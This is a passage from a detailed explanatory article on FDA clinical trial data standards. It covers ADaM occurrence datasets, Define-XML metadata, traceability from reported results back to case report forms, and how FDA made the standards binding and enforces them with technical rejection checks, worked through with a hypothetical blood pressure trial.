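| BP301-1044 | Week 8 | 5 Nov 2025 | 59 | 136 | Y |

ADT is the date, and ADY is the study day, counted from the first dose as day 1. ANL01FL marks the reading that the sponsor used. Because the sponsor kept both rows, a reviewer can use the other reading instead, or average the two to get 140. If the sponsor had left the first reading out of ADVS, the reviewer would have had to find it in SDTM.

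### Counting events

Sponsors use ADaM's occurrence data structure (OCCDS) for adverse events, which have no AVAL to average. They also use it for medical history and for other medicines that participants take. PHUSE defines occurrence analysis as counting the people who have a given record or term. Each row of ADAE, the adverse event dataset, contains the coded term from SDTM, along with the person's treatment arm and other columns from ADSL.

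Someone who faints three times has three rows in ADAE but should be counted once, so sponsors flag first occurrences. AOCCFL marks a person's first event of any kind, and a related flag marks the first event under each term. To get a rate, the reviewer divides the number of people with the event by the number of people in the arm. The number in the arm comes from ADSL because ADAE omits most people who never had an event.

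Another flag, TRTEMFL, marks treatment-emergent events, which usually means those that began or got worse after the first dose. The flag can depend on a guess about an incomplete date. Suppose patient 1044 recalls fainting "sometime in September." SDTM has only "2025-09", but the sponsor needs a full date to compare with the start of treatment on 8 September. The faint counts as treatment-emergent if the sponsor fills in 8 September, but if it fills in 1 September, the faint came before treatment and drops out of the main safety table. FDA tells sponsors to complete partial dates only where the planned analysis requires it, and to flag those they complete. It also wants the original text of the date kept in the ADaM dataset, so a reviewer can see both "2025-09" and the completed date.

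Sponsors may submit several adverse event datasets for one study, for instance when participants take more than one drug and each drug needs its own treatment-emergent flag. PHUSE warns that some reviewers expect a single dataset and may ask the sponsor to prepare one. FDA sometimes requests additional ADaM datasets after a submission, and PHUSE reports that sponsors have handled these requests in different ways.

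### Where the structures do not fit

FDA says that ADaM generally helps its reviewers but does not support every analysis they need. ADaM's structures do not support analysing several outcomes at once or measuring how they vary together. For example, a statistician needs the changes in systolic and diastolic pressure in the same row to find out whether the people with the largest fall in one also had the largest fall in the other. ADVS has them in separate rows because each row has only one parameter. FDA tells sponsors to supplement their ADaM datasets where necessary, after talking to the reviewing division. The extra data may be simple to prepare, but each sponsor and division must settle the layout.

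Other difficulties come from CDISC's rule for adding columns to the basic data structure. A sponsor can add a column if its value can be calculated from AVAL and BASE on the same row, by the same method for every parameter. This rule allows CHG but not the nadir, which is the lowest value so far, because finding the nadir requires data from other rows. But statisticians often need the nadir, for example to tell how much a tumor has grown since it was smallest.

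Sponsors can comply by treating the nadir as a second baseline, as in Minjoe's example with BASETYPE. This roughly doubles the number of rows, and Ghazaryan notes that the duplicates can confuse reviewers. Putting the nadir and the change from it in separate columns is easier to read but breaks the rule. Minjoe would still add the columns, because the compliant version uses the baseline columns for something other than baseline. A sponsor who adds them can either label the dataset as "other", which complies but makes automated checking harder, or keep the usual label and explain the departure in the reviewer's guide. If the goal is to let a reviewer compute the result easily, the extra columns are the better choice.

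### What ADaM 3.0 would change

FDA assessed drafts of ADaM 3.0 and its implementation guide in 2025. That year, Ghazaryan expected the new version to formally address the nadir problem and two others.

ADSL allows only one row per person, so it cannot properly describe someone who takes part in a study more than once. Minjoe gives the example of a person who started treatment A in May 2023 and treatment B that October. A proposed participation-level dataset, ADPL, would have a row for each enrollment, with its own treatment and start date. It would correspond to the new DC domain in SDTM 3.0. The rules already allow sponsors to submit such a dataset alongside ADSL, under the "other" label.

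The second proposal is about results that more than one person or group assesses. In a cancer trial, both the treating physician and an independent reviewer may judge when the disease got worse. Under the current rules, the sponsor has to put the assessor's role in PARAM or make a separate dataset for each assessor. A new column, PARQUAL, would hold the role instead, which would make it simpler to produce the same table for both assessors. A companion column, PARQTYPE, would limit PARQUAL to approved kinds of information, probably assessors and drug names. CDISC put PARQUAL in the draft of version 1.2 of the guide, then removed it because team members feared sponsors would misuse it. Some of CDISC's guides to particular diseases still include the column, so a sponsor that follows one of them can break the general rules. Minjoe, who has worked on the ADaM team since 2001, says she cannot guarantee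 that any of these proposals will reach the final standard.

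## The define file and the path from a result back to the patient

A reviewer who opens ADVS, the blood pressure analysis dataset for BP301, finds "LOCF" beside patient 1042's week 8 value and can look up the abbreviation. But the reviewer can't tell from CDISC's standards which earlier readings the sponsor would carry forward, or how it handled patients who had none. Sponsors explain these choices in the define file, define.xml, which describes every dataset in the submission column by column. FDA considers it "arguably the most important part" of a data submission, and reports that reviewers often find it poorly documented.

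A sponsor writes one define file for the SDTM datasets and another for the ADaM datasets. Both are in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information so that a program can read it. The sponsor also supplies a style sheet, which lets a web browser display each file as tables with links. Earlier versions of CDISC's Define-XML standard allowed a PDF instead, according to PHUSE's *What is the Define File?*, an introduction for people who work with animal study data. Version 2.0 made XML the only option.

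Sources disagree about whether FDA requires the next version, 2.1. According to *Define-XML 2.1 Support*, a page from Pinnacle 21, which makes software for checking submissions, CDISC published it in May 2019 and FDA's catalog required it from 15 March 2023. Quick also calls it required. Cytel's *It’s Time to Move, Time to Move to Define-XML 2.1* (2023) calls it recommended for studies starting from that date, and notes that FDA had set no end date for version 2.0. FDA's December 2025 guide supports Cytel's reading, since it states only a strong preference for "version 2.0 or later."

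### What the define file contains

The define file lists the datasets and what one row of each represents. In ADVS, a row is one parameter for one person at one visit. Version 2.1 also lets the sponsor name a different standard for each dataset. Quick describes sponsors that followed version 3.3 of the SDTM guide for most of a study but took the subject visits domain from version 3.4, because FDA had asked for extra columns in that domain. A reviewer can now see that mixture in the define file instead of inferring it from the columns.

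The define file has an entry for each column, giving its name, label, data type and length. If the column allows only certain values, the entry points to a code list. For the severity of adverse events, the list might contain "Mild," "Moderate" and "Severe." PHUSE notes that there is no definitive guidance on whether to list every value the form offered or only those that occurred in the study. If BP301's list contains only "Mild," a reviewer can't tell from the list whether nobody had a severe event or the form had no box for one.

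The define file also gives the origin of each column. CDISC's *Define-XML Terminology* (2021) has fixed lists of origin types and sources, meaning the parties responsible. In BP301, the investigator collected VSORRES, the blood pressure as entered, and the sponsor derived CHG, the change from baseline. Columns that the sponsor copied unchanged from another dataset have the type "predecessor." Formedix, which sells software for managing trial standards, explains that the entry for a collected value can link to the page of the case report form where the site recorded it.

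A derived column needs a method, written as a formula or in words. Some methods are several pages long, and sponsors may put those in the reviewer's guide or in a separate document. Pinnacle 21's *Do's and Don'ts of Define.xml Webinar Q&A* finds no rule favoring either, so a reviewer may have to check both.

### Rules that apply only to some values

Some columns need more than one description. In SUPPVS, where BP301's sponsor put the data that had no place in the vital signs domain, the QVAL column contains "LARGE" for the cuff size and "5" for the minutes of rest. No code list or unit fits both. Define-XML handles this with value-level metadata, which are descriptions that apply only to rows that meet a condition. If QNAM is VSCUFF, QVAL comes from a list of cuff sizes, and if QNAM is VSREST, it is a whole number of minutes.

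StudySAS Blog's *Define.xml for SUPPQUAL* (2026), written for programmers who prepare submissions, explains that the entry for QVAL points to a list of special cases. Each case points to a condition and has its own description with an origin and, where needed, a code list. If the sponsor leaves out one of these links, the reviewer cannot interpret the value and will probably send a query.

The origin can also vary from row to row. Formedix's *How to describe multiple origins for a value in Define-XML 2* gives the example of body temperature, which may come sometimes from the form and sometimes from an electronic data transfer. Under version 1, the sponsor could write both origins in one entry. Since version 2, the sponsor has had to state the condition under which each applies, so a reviewer can tell which temperatures a person typed in.

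Patient 1042's week 8 value needs an entry of this kind, because most values in AVAL are readings and this one is not. Here is a simplified version:

```xml
<ValueListDef OID="VL.ADVS.AVAL">
  <ItemRef ItemOID="IT.AVAL.LOCF" MethodOID="MT.LOCF">
    <WhereClauseRef WhereClauseOID="WC.SYSBP.LOCF"/>
  </ItemRef>
</ValueListDef>

<WhereClauseDef OID="WC.SYSBP.LOCF">
  PARAMCD = "SYSBP" and DTYPE = "LOCF"
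</WhereClauseDef>

<ItemDef OID="IT.AVAL.LOCF" Name="AVAL" DataType="integer">
  <Origin Type="Derived" Source="Sponsor"/>
</ItemDef>

<MethodDef OID="MT.LOCF" Type="Imputation">
  If a person has no week 8 reading, use the latest earlier
  reading taken after the first dose. If there is none,
  create no week 8 row.
</MethodDef>
```

An OID is a name that lets one part of the file refer to another. The first block attaches a special case to AVAL, and the second limits that case to systolic pressures with "LOCF" in DTYPE. The third shows that the sponsor derived the value, and the last gives the rule for deriving it. A real file would have another entry for ordinary readings, which come directly from VSSTRESN in the vital signs domain.

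The last sentence of the method affects the result. A patient who took the pill for a week and quit before any further measurement has no week 8 row, so the average excludes them. A reviewer who thinks such patients should count as failures can see in the define file that the sponsor left them out.

### Methods that leave the reader guessing

StudySAS Blog's *A Define.xml Review Checklist I Actually Use Before Submission* proposes checking each method by asking whether another programmer could recreate the column from the SDTM dataset and the define file alone. "Partial dates were imputed" fails. In the blog's improved version, an adverse event with only a year and month gets the first day of that month, and the sponsor uses the completed date only to decide whether the event is treatment-emergent.

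Under this rule, the main safety table leaves out the faint that patient 1044 could date only to September. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it will exclude some events that began after the first dose, and can redo the count with the uncertain events included. If the sponsor had written only "partial dates were imputed", a reviewer would have to compare the original and completed dates to work out what the sponsor did.

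Another of the blog's examples is the study day. The description "Derived from reference start date" doesn't explain that the convention has no day 0. The day of the first dose is day 1 and the day before is day −1, so the sponsor adds one to the difference between the dates only if the event falls on or after the day of the first dose. Patient 1044 had the first dose on 8 September and a reading on 30 October. A programmer who only subtracts the dates gets 52 for that reading, while ADVS has 53.

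A precise method can also be wrong. The blog describes a flag that should mark the last value before treatment but also marks readings taken after the first dose on the same day. Sometimes the sponsor changes the data shortly before submission without updating the description. These are one practitioner's observations, with no count of how often such faults occur. But FDA also singles out derived variables when it asks sponsors for complete detail.

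### Annotated forms and reviewer's guides

The annotated case report form is a blank copy of the form with the name of a dataset variable beside every box, showing where each answer was recorded. On BP301's week 4 page, the note beside the systolic pressure box shows that the number went into VSORRES, in the row where VSTESTCD is SYSBP. The note beside the cuff size box points to VSCUFF in SUPPVS.

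If the sponsor collected something but didn't submit it, FDA wants its box on the annotated form marked "NOT SUBMITTED" and an explanation in the reviewer's guide. A reviewer can't find such omissions from the datasets alone, because they look the same whether the sponsor left out the data or never collected it. FDA would like to receive the annotated form as early as the protocol. PHUSE advises sponsors to include pages for electronic questionnaires, but not for central laboratory results or heart tracings.

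Each study normally has two reviewer's guides, one for the SDTM datasets and one for the ADaM datasets, and FDA recommends both. In the SDTM guide, the sponsor explains in prose such things as why it created a custom domain or why some automated checks still report errors. The ADaM guide repeats parts of the protocol, the analysis plan and the define file so that a reviewer has one place to start. It also gives the version of the statistical software and the operating system, which a reviewer may need if the same program produces slightly different numbers at FDA.

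This repetition creates work for sponsors. The version of MedDRA, the dictionary for adverse events, may appear in the data, the define file, the reviewer's guide and the tables of the study report. Quick warns that discrepancies between documents can raise questions about data quality and delay the review. If the define file and the guide give different rules for missing readings, the reviewer has to recompute the column both ways or ask the sponsor.

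### The source code FDA asks for

FDA asks for the programs behind the primary and secondary efficacy analyses, which test whether the drug works. These include the programs that built the ADaM datasets and those that produced the tables and figures. It is unclear from the wording whether sponsors should send the code for every ADaM dataset or only for those used in the efficacy analyses. FDA also asks for the code for any additional results in the clinical studies section of the drug's label. In its general guide, FDA does not ask for the programs that produced the safety tables or converted the original database into SDTM.

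The programs can settle details that the written method leaves open. For example, BP301's method doesn't specify which reading to carry forward if a patient had two on the last day before dropping out. The program has to use one of them, perhaps the one with the higher row number, and a reviewer can find that line of code and change it.

Sponsors send the code as plain text, and FDA tells them not to include Windows executable files. A reviewer can so read all of it, but running it may take some work, because company programs often call other programs that exist only on the company's computers. PHUSE suggests that sponsors ask FDA beforehand whether the agency needs code it can run.

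### What FDA means by traceability

FDA defines traceability as an understanding of how the results in the study report, the analysis datasets, the tabulation datasets and the source data relate to one another. FDA lists four things that traceability lets a reviewer do, which the table applies to BP301.

| What the reviewer can do | Example from BP301 | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how the sponsor built an analysis dataset | Which SDTM datasets went into ADVS? | Define file, analysis guide, source code |
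| Find the observations and algorithm behind a variable | Which reading became patient 1042's week 8 value, and why? | Method in the define file, source columns in ADVS |
| Understand how the sponsor calculated a confidence interval or p-value | Which statistical model compared the pill with placebo? | Analysis plan, source code |
| Relate counts in the report to the data | Why does a table show four people on the pill when the sponsor assigned five? | Population flags in ADSL |

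CDISC distinguishes two kinds of traceability. Metadata traceability describes how the sponsor obtained a column, such as by the carry-forward method above, and the reader applies that description to the data to find the reading the sponsor used. Data point traceability identifies the exact source row, using three optional columns in the analysis dataset. SRCDOM gives the source dataset, SRCVAR the column and SRCSEQ the row number. For patient 1042's week 8 value, they contain VS, VSSTRESN and 2.

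A reviewer benefits from having both the source columns and the description. The source columns show that the 138 came from row 2, but not whether the analysis plan called for that row. A reviewer with only the description has to find the row for each person and may misunderstand the rule. If the sponsor averages two readings, no single row number is correct, and the reviewer has to rely on the description unless the sponsor keeps both readings in the analysis dataset.

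FDA asks sponsors to copy the SDTM variables used in a derivation into the ADaM dataset when practical. CDISC has published a set of traceability examples and guidelines for submitting ADaM metadata. FDA evaluated version 1.0 of each and concluded that neither fits its current needs. It refers sponsors to the comments it sent CDISC and to the division reviewing their drug.

### Describing the results themselves

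The define file describes the datasets, but the results in the study report are usually in a PDF. To trace a result to its data, a reviewer has to know which dataset, rows and column the sponsor used. Analysis Results Metadata, an optional CDISC extension to the ADaM define file, records these for each result. For the change in systolic pressure in BP301, the entry would identify the table in the report and list ADVS as the dataset, CHG as the column and week 8 as the visit. It would also include the analysis program or a link to it.

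Each entry gives the purpose of the analysis and the reason for it, both from fixed CDISC code lists. From these, a reviewer can tell which analyses the sponsor planned in the protocol and which it added after seeing the data, provided the sponsor labels them honestly.

The newer Analysis Results Standard, which CDISC first published in 2024, also lets sponsors specify an analysis before the trial ends and store the results as data, with each number linked to the method and patient group used to calculate it. A program could then compare a recomputed average with the reported one without anyone copying figures out of a PDF.

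In its December 2025 guide, FDA lists the CDISC documents it has evaluated, and neither standard is among them. FDA usually tests whether a new data standard works with its review process and software before supporting it. Yet at least some reviewers want the same information. In a question that PHUSE answered in 2023, a sponsor said FDA had asked for a table of the outputs from its main trials, with links to the code and primary ADaM datasets for each. The sponsor noted that the request differed from Analysis Results Metadata and appeared in no FDA guidance. PHUSE suggested adding the links to the analysis guide, or sending a list of programs if the request came after submission. Either would help the reviewer, but the layout would differ from one sponsor to the next.

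### From a mean of −11 to one box on a form

In a version of BP301 small enough to follow in full, the sponsor assigned only five people to the pill. One of them, patient 1043, never took it. The study report gives a mean change in systolic pressure of −11 at week 8 for the four who did.

The reviewer opens the program for that table and finds that it reads ADVS. It selects systolic pressure at week 8 for people who were assigned to the pill and belong to the safety population, which leaves four rows:

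| USUBJID | BASE | AVAL | CHG | DTYPE | SRCDOM | SRCVAR | SRCSEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP301-1042 | 150 | 138 | -12 | LOCF | VS | VSSTRESN | 2 |
| BP301-1047 | 156 | 141 | -15 | | VS | VSSTRESN | 3 |
| BP301-1051 | 148 | 139 | -9 | | VS | VSSTRESN | 3 |
| BP301-1056 | 152 | 144 | -8 | | VS | VSSTRESN | 3 |

The changes add up to −44, and −44 divided by 4 is −11, so the reported mean is correct for these rows. One of the four values, marked "LOCF" in the first row, is an estimate. The define file gives the rule for estimating it, and the source columns point to row 2 of patient 1042's vital signs.

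In VS, row 2 records a systolic pressure of 138 on 6 October, at the week 4 visit. Row 3, for week 8, has "NOT DONE" and "PATIENT AWAY" instead of a result. The sponsor therefore applied its rule correctly. The three source columns give the source of AVAL but not of BASE, so to check the baseline the reviewer finds the row in ADVS that has the baseline flag. That row points to row 1 in VS, where the pressure is 150.

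The SDTM define file lists the origin of VSORRES as collected and links to the week 4 page of the annotated form. The reviewer can see which box the 138 came from, but the annotated form is blank. Patient 1042 neither died nor dropped out because of an adverse event, so the sponsor did not have to submit the completed form. The reviewer has to request the completed page, which shows 138 in the box for systolic pressure and the same date.

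Once the reviewer has found the estimate, they can test how much it affects the mean change. Without patient 1042, the mean change is −32 divided by 3, or about −10.7. If patient 1042 had stopped taking the pill and returned to a pressure of 150, the change would be 0 and the mean −8. So the reason for the missed visit matters more than its effect on the reported average suggests, and a reviewer might ask the sponsor whether the patient took the pill while away.

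### Old data in a new format

In BP301 the sponsor built SDTM from the forms, ADaM from SDTM and the report from ADaM. Sponsors of older trials often computed their results from datasets in their own layout instead, and may convert the data years later for an application. FDA calls traceability one of the most problematic issues in any such conversion, and lists the problems with three ways of converting the data.

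In a hypothetical older trial, BP107, a patient had readings of 158 and 150 before treatment. The original analysis dataset has a baseline of 154, but the program that calculated it is lost.

The sponsor might convert only the collected data to SDTM and submit the old analysis datasets as they are. The reviewer finds 158 and 150 in SDTM and 154 in the analysis dataset, and can guess that the sponsor averaged them. But the old dataset has no source columns, and its patient numbers and visit names may not match those in SDTM. Among the five problems FDA lists with this approach are that reviewers can confirm derived and estimated values only to a limited extent, and that they have difficulty finding where entries on the form went unless the sponsor annotates the form again.

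The sponsor might instead convert the collected data to SDTM and, separately, the old analysis data to ADaM. FDA's list of problems then grows to eight, and they are harder to notice because every column has a standard name and the submission looks complete. The ADaM datasets don't come from the SDTM datasets, and the two conversions may have treated the same data differently. If one dropped unscheduled visits and the other kept them, the reviewer cannot recreate the analysis data from SDTM. Results in the study report are also hard to trace back to the ADaM datasets.

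The sponsor might instead convert the collected data to SDTM and then build new ADaM datasets from that. This restores the link between the two, but FDA lists six problems with the approach. Its main concern is that the new ADaM datasets may not reproduce the numbers in the study report, which came from the old analysis data. If the new ADVS gives a mean change of −10.4 and the report gives −11, the reviewer doesn't know whether the original calculation or the conversion was wrong.

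FDA does not recommend any of these approaches over the others. It asks the sponsor to include a conversion plan and report in the reviewer's guide, covering the problems the sponsor solved and those that remain. When the sponsor submits the old datasets, FDA also asks for two annotated copies of the form, one showing the old variables and one showing the SDTM variables. A reviewer can use the two copies to match variable names, but no documentation can replace a lost program. FDA prefers that sponsors avoid the problem by designing their forms around a data collection standard, such as CDISC's CDASH, before the trial starts.

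The documentation of a recent trial can also fall behind its data. When a sponsor sends updated SDTM datasets, FDA wants a new define file and reviewer's guide that cover all the datasets, including the unchanged ones. According to PHUSE, when FDA asked for additional ADaM datasets after a submission, some sponsors sent a define file for only the new datasets and a few sent none, depending on how quickly they had to respond.

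### Checking the site's own records

Suppose the nurse wrote 148 in patient 1042's chart at week 4, and someone typed 138 into the case report form. The form, VS, ADVS and the study report would all agree, and a reviewer could trace the number from the report back to the form without finding the mistake. With the correct reading, patient 1042's change would be −2 and the mean change would be −8.5.

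FDA relies on site inspections to find such errors, and it uses sponsors' datasets to help choose which sites to inspect. It asks for a protocol deviations domain (DV) in every submission, with a row for each departure from the protocol, such as a late visit or a wrong dose. Reviewers use DV to compare sites, and a site with far more deviations than the others is an obvious candidate for inspection.

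Inspectors also take listings of each site's data with them. With a listing for patient 1042, an inspector can look up 6 October in the chart and see 148 where the sponsor's data have 138. FDA intends to produce the deviations part of the listings directly from DV once it has the software. FDA's *Study Data Standards Resources* includes separate guidance for each center on the material sponsors submit for planning inspections.

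Some trials have no paper chart. If a blood pressure monitor sends its reading straight to a database, the original record is electronic, and the inspector depends on whoever kept it. In 2013, FDA published nonbinding recommendations on how sponsors and sites should capture, review and retain such records. Whether the record is paper or electronic, inspectors can only compare the data with what was recorded at the time. If a nurse misread the monitor and wrote 138 in the chart, the data will match the chart and the inspector won't detect the error.

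## How the standards became binding

CDISC is a private nonprofit and has no power to make sponsors use SDTM, ADaM or a define file. FDA could recommend the standards, as it recommended electronic files in 1999, but sponsors could decline. FDA's own regulations (21 CFR 10.115(d)) bar it from creating legally enforceable duties through guidance, so most of its guidance includes a notice that readers should treat the contents as recommendations. FDA was still relying on recommendations in February 2012, when it issued draft guidance on how sponsors "may" submit standardized study data (Gaffney, 2012, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Standardizing Electronic Submission of Study Data*).

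### Guidance with the force of law

Five months later, Congress gave FDA a way around its own restriction. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, signed on 9 July 2012, added section 745A to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 745A(a) requires sponsors to submit applications for drugs and biologics in the electronic format that FDA specifies in guidance. FDA must invite public comment before it makes the guidance final, and then wait at least 24 months before requiring the format. Congress also let FDA set a timetable for further standards and decide who can have a waiver or an exemption.

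The power covers only the format of a submission. It let FDA set the layout of the patient data, which the 1985 regulation had left to sponsors.

As part of its user-fee program, under which companies pay toward the cost of reviews, FDA had also committed to publishing final guidance on the data standards sponsors must use. FDA listed this commitment as due by 31 December 2014 and completed on 17 December.

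FDA published two guidances that month. In the first, it explained how it interprets section 745A(a). In the second, on standardized study data, it used the new power for the first time on trial datasets. FDA left the usual notice about recommendations out of both. FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014), the announcement of the first guidance, explains that the words "must" and "required" mark the binding parts.

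### Who has to comply, and from when

Sponsors must use the standards in FDA's Data Standards Catalog for every study that started after 17 December 2016 and is submitted in an NDA, an ANDA or certain BLAs. For certain INDs, the requirement covers studies that started after 17 December 2017. The requirement applies to animal studies as well as trials in people, and to amendments, supplements and reports that a sponsor sends later.

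Some FDA documents give the date as 18 December, because the Federal Register announced the guidance a day after FDA published it. The difference has no practical effect. *Study Data Standards in eCTD* (Fitzmartin, Hussong and colleagues, 2016), a webinar by FDA staff for sponsors, gave 18 December 2016 as the first day a new study would have to comply.

The word "certain" covers two exclusions. FDA exempts noncommercial INDs, which are for products that nobody intends to distribute commercially. These INDs include applications from physicians who run their own studies and requests to treat a patient with an unapproved drug in an emergency. FDA also leaves out devices that CBER regulates as biologics, such as tests for screening blood donors, because Congress dealt with devices in a separate part of section 745A.

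The noncommercial exemption seems to cover the application rather than the study. For example, a university physician who tested an old blood pressure drug under a noncommercial IND in 2019 could send FDA the data in any layout. If a company later included the trial in an NDA, the wording of the guidance would require the company to submit the data in standard form.

A sponsor can ask FDA for a waiver only to use a different version of a supported standard, generally one that FDA used to support. FDA will not grant a waiver for data that follow none of its supported standards. The sponsor has to give a reason and describe the alternative, and FDA wants the request no later than the protocol. Freund reported in a trade newsletter that drugmakers had complained that the draft guidance set no deadline for FDA's answer. In the final version, FDA said it generally intends to reply within 30 days.

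### The day a study starts

FDA applies the requirement according to when a study starts, which lets a sponsor find out which standards apply while it is still designing the forms, the database and the analysis plan. If FDA had instead applied it to every application that arrived after a certain date, sponsors would have had to convert trials that had begun years earlier on forms designed for other layouts, with the traceability problems that FDA associates with conversion. FDA expects sponsors to choose standards during planning and to raise any difficulties by the end of phase 2, the mid-sized trials that precede the main ones. It considers the meeting just before an application too late to raise them.

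A trial's start date depends on the first consent from someone who goes on to enroll. Suppose three people sign consent forms for a trial in December 2016:

| Person | Date of consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 December | Fails the entry tests |
| B | 19 December | Enrolls |
| C | 21 December | Enrolls |

The trial started on 19 December, when B signed, so the sponsor has to use the standards. If A had passed the entry tests and enrolled, the start date would have been 12 December and the whole trial would have been exempt, including patients who joined in 2018. For an animal study, the start date is the day the study director signs the protocol.

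FDA added these definitions after public comments on the draft. They make the date easy to establish, but they also slowed the change. A trial that started in November 2016 and ran for five years could reach FDA in 2022 in the sponsor's own layout, alongside newer trials in SDTM. FDA also depends on the sponsor for the date, which it reads from the trial summary (TS) dataset.

### Changing versions without a new law

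In its binding guidance, FDA told sponsors to use whatever the Catalog lists rather than fixing the versions in the guidance itself. FDA can change the Catalog through a notice in the Federal Register. Congress did not name SDTM or any other standard in section 745A(a).

| Document | What it settles | Binding? | Changes since it first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 745A(a) | FDA may require an electronic format | Yes | None |
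| Study data guidance | Which submissions must comply, exemptions, waivers, timetable | Yes | Revised in 2020 and 2021 |
| Data Standards Catalog | Which standards and versions, and from what date | Yes, through the guidance | Updated by notice, once in 2025 |
| Conformance Guide | How to prepare the data | No | 37 new versions from January 2014 to December 2025 |

The parts that change most often are the easiest for FDA to change. The Catalog makes version 3.4 of the SDTM guide mandatory for BP301, which began in the summer of 2025. FDA's request for a second laboratory dataset in American units appears only in the Conformance Guide, so BP301's sponsor could legally omit that dataset, though a reviewer might then ask for it. FDA allows alternatives to the Conformance Guide as long as they satisfy the statutes and regulations. Readers have not always found it clear which parts are advice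 and which are obligations, and in October 2022 FDA revised the guide to clarify what it meant by "require."

The Catalog lists when FDA starts and stops supporting each version, and when the requirement begins and ends. FDA supports a version if it has the staff procedures and software to receive, process, review and archive data in that version. Where the Catalog lists several versions, the sponsor can choose among them. FDA generally skips its usual testing for a version that only corrects errors. It made 17 assessments of data models, documents and terminologies in 2025.

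The 12 months' notice for a new version of a standard starts on the transition date, which is the first 15 March after FDA announces the version. For an entirely new standard, the notice is 24 months. FDA interprets the statute's 24-month minimum as not applying to updates, and it treats even a change from version 3.0 to 4.0 as an update.

If FDA announced support for SDTM 3.0 on 1 March 2027, the transition date would be 15 March 2027, and the version would be mandatory for studies starting from 15 March 2028. An announcement on 1 April 2027 would move the transition date to March 2028 and the requirement to March 2029. Sponsors therefore have between 12 and 24 months from the announcement, depending on the time of year.

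A system that changes by notice can also be hard to follow. FDA's *Electronic Study Data Submission; Data Standards* (2020) announced that the agency would require SDTM guide 3.3 and Define-XML 2.1 for marketing applications from 15 March 2022. Yet the Conformance Guide still states only a preference, which helps explain why software companies disagree about Define-XML 2.1. The notice also gives a date of March 2023 for "noncommercial INDs," which FDA exempts, so the agency presumably meant commercial INDs.

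### Cost, time and companies already using SDTM

According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA expected the requirement to make submissions easier and cheaper for both itself and industry to review, analyze and archive. The initial costs fell on sponsors that still used their own layouts. FDA estimated that some of them might spend $350,000 to $1 million on hardware and software, $500,000 to $1 million on setting up data operations and $100,000 to $250,000 on training. A company with all three expenses would spend $950,000 to $2.25 million. That is little compared with the cost of a large drug trial, but it could matter to a company with one product and no revenue. FDA's notice does not give a similar estimate of what companies would save.

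Industry also asked for more time to adopt new versions. Freund reports that the draft allowed 12 months, some companies wanted 24, and FDA settled on 18. FDA later replaced the 18-month period with the March timetable, which can still leave sponsors as little as 12 months but fixes the day of the year when any change takes effect.

When the requirement began, it mostly made compulsory what large parts of the industry already did voluntarily. In fiscal year 2016, 76 percent of the study data in all NDA submissions was in SDTM, and for new NDAs the figure was 85 percent, according to Fitzmartin and colleagues. FDA counted somewhat generously, including submissions in which one or more studies were labeled as SDTM or had a similar structure, so some of the data may not have met the standard. Barrie Nelson, a vice president of CDISC, wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that most companies had considerable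 experience with the standards and should find compliance easy. CDISC had an interest in saying so, but FDA's figures for new NDAs are consistent with his view.

Sponsors of international trials had another reason to switch. Japan's drug regulator began requiring standardized data in October 2016, two months before FDA.

### Rejection on arrival

FDA may refuse to file an NDA or BLA whose data do not follow the required standards, and may refuse to receive an ANDA for the same reason. Either refusal stops the drug's review. In their 2016 webinar, Fitzmartin and colleagues told sponsors that FDA did not want to use this power for nonconforming data. Instead, it planned to have a program check each submission on arrival and return any that failed, before the data reached FDA's archive or reviewers. The sponsor could then correct the files and resubmit them.

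FDA promised 30 days' notice before it turned on the checks, and it took almost five years to turn them on. It began sending warnings on 15 March 2021 and rejecting submissions on 15 September 2021, according to Chen and Crandall's *FDA Conformance Analysis and Upcoming Implementation of Technical Rejection Criteria* (2021).

The checks rely on how sponsors package an application. FDA receives most applications in a standard folder structure, the electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD), with animal studies in module 4 and trials in people in module 5. Each study has a tagging file that lists and labels its documents and datasets. The program begins with check 1789, which fails if the sponsor put a file in a study's folder without listing it in the tagging file. It then runs three checks on the data.

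Check 1734 tests for the TS dataset, ts.xpt, and the study start date inside it. The study identifier must match the one in the tagging file, and the date must be in a valid format. The program uses this date to determine whether the standards apply. If BP301 had started in 2015, the program would stop here and accept the trial in the sponsor's own layout. Sponsors of older trials can send a simplified TS with little more than the identifier and the date.

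Check 1735 covers the labels in the tagging file. BP301's sponsor has to label the demographics dataset as SDTM, the subject-level dataset as ADaM, and each define file as a data definition. In the first three months of 2021, 231 studies failed this check, and in 78 percent of them the define file had the wrong label. Sponsors had often given it the same label as the datasets.

Check 1736 tests for the files a reviewer can hardly begin without. For SDTM, these are the demographics dataset (dm.xpt) and a define file, and for ADaM, the subject-level dataset (adsl.xpt) and a define file.

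These checks are easy to pass. BP301's sponsor could leave out the vital signs dataset, which contains every blood pressure reading in the trial, and the program would still accept the submission. FDA uses separate rules to check the quality of the data.

### Why so many submissions failed

Before checks 1734 and 1736 were enforced, Chen and Crandall applied them to every submission CDER received in 2020. Most submissions contain no study data, so the table counts only those with data in the folders that the checks cover.

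| Type of application | Submissions | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDA | 635 | 175 | 27.6% |
| BLA | 268 | 90 | 33.6% |
| NDA | 693 | 271 | 39.1% |
| Commercial IND | 1,907 | 1,086 | 57.0% |
| All | 3,503 | 1,622 | 46.3% |

Four years after the deadline, FDA would have rejected almost half of these submissions. But the table is weak evidence of how many trials were in SDTM, because 1,559 of the 1,622 failures involved check 1734, which concerns the start date. Fifty-six percent of animal studies failed, compared with 24 percent of human trials. Animal studies account for the high failure rate among commercial INDs, since FDA does not apply these checks to the human trials in INDs.

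From January to March 2021, 966 studies lacked a TS dataset. In 831 of them, the sponsor had sent a written report of an animal study with no datasets, apparently not realizing that the report needed a small data file giving the study's start date. Only 112 of the 966 were trials in people. In all of 2020, 94 human trials failed check 1736 because they lacked a basic dataset or define file. The true number may be higher, because the program did not run that check on studies that had already failed check 1734.

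Most failures were therefore easy to fix. FDA published a worksheet that takes sponsors through the checks, along with scripts in the free programming languages R and Python for creating a simplified TS. PHUSE offered an online tool that creates one from an identifier and a date.

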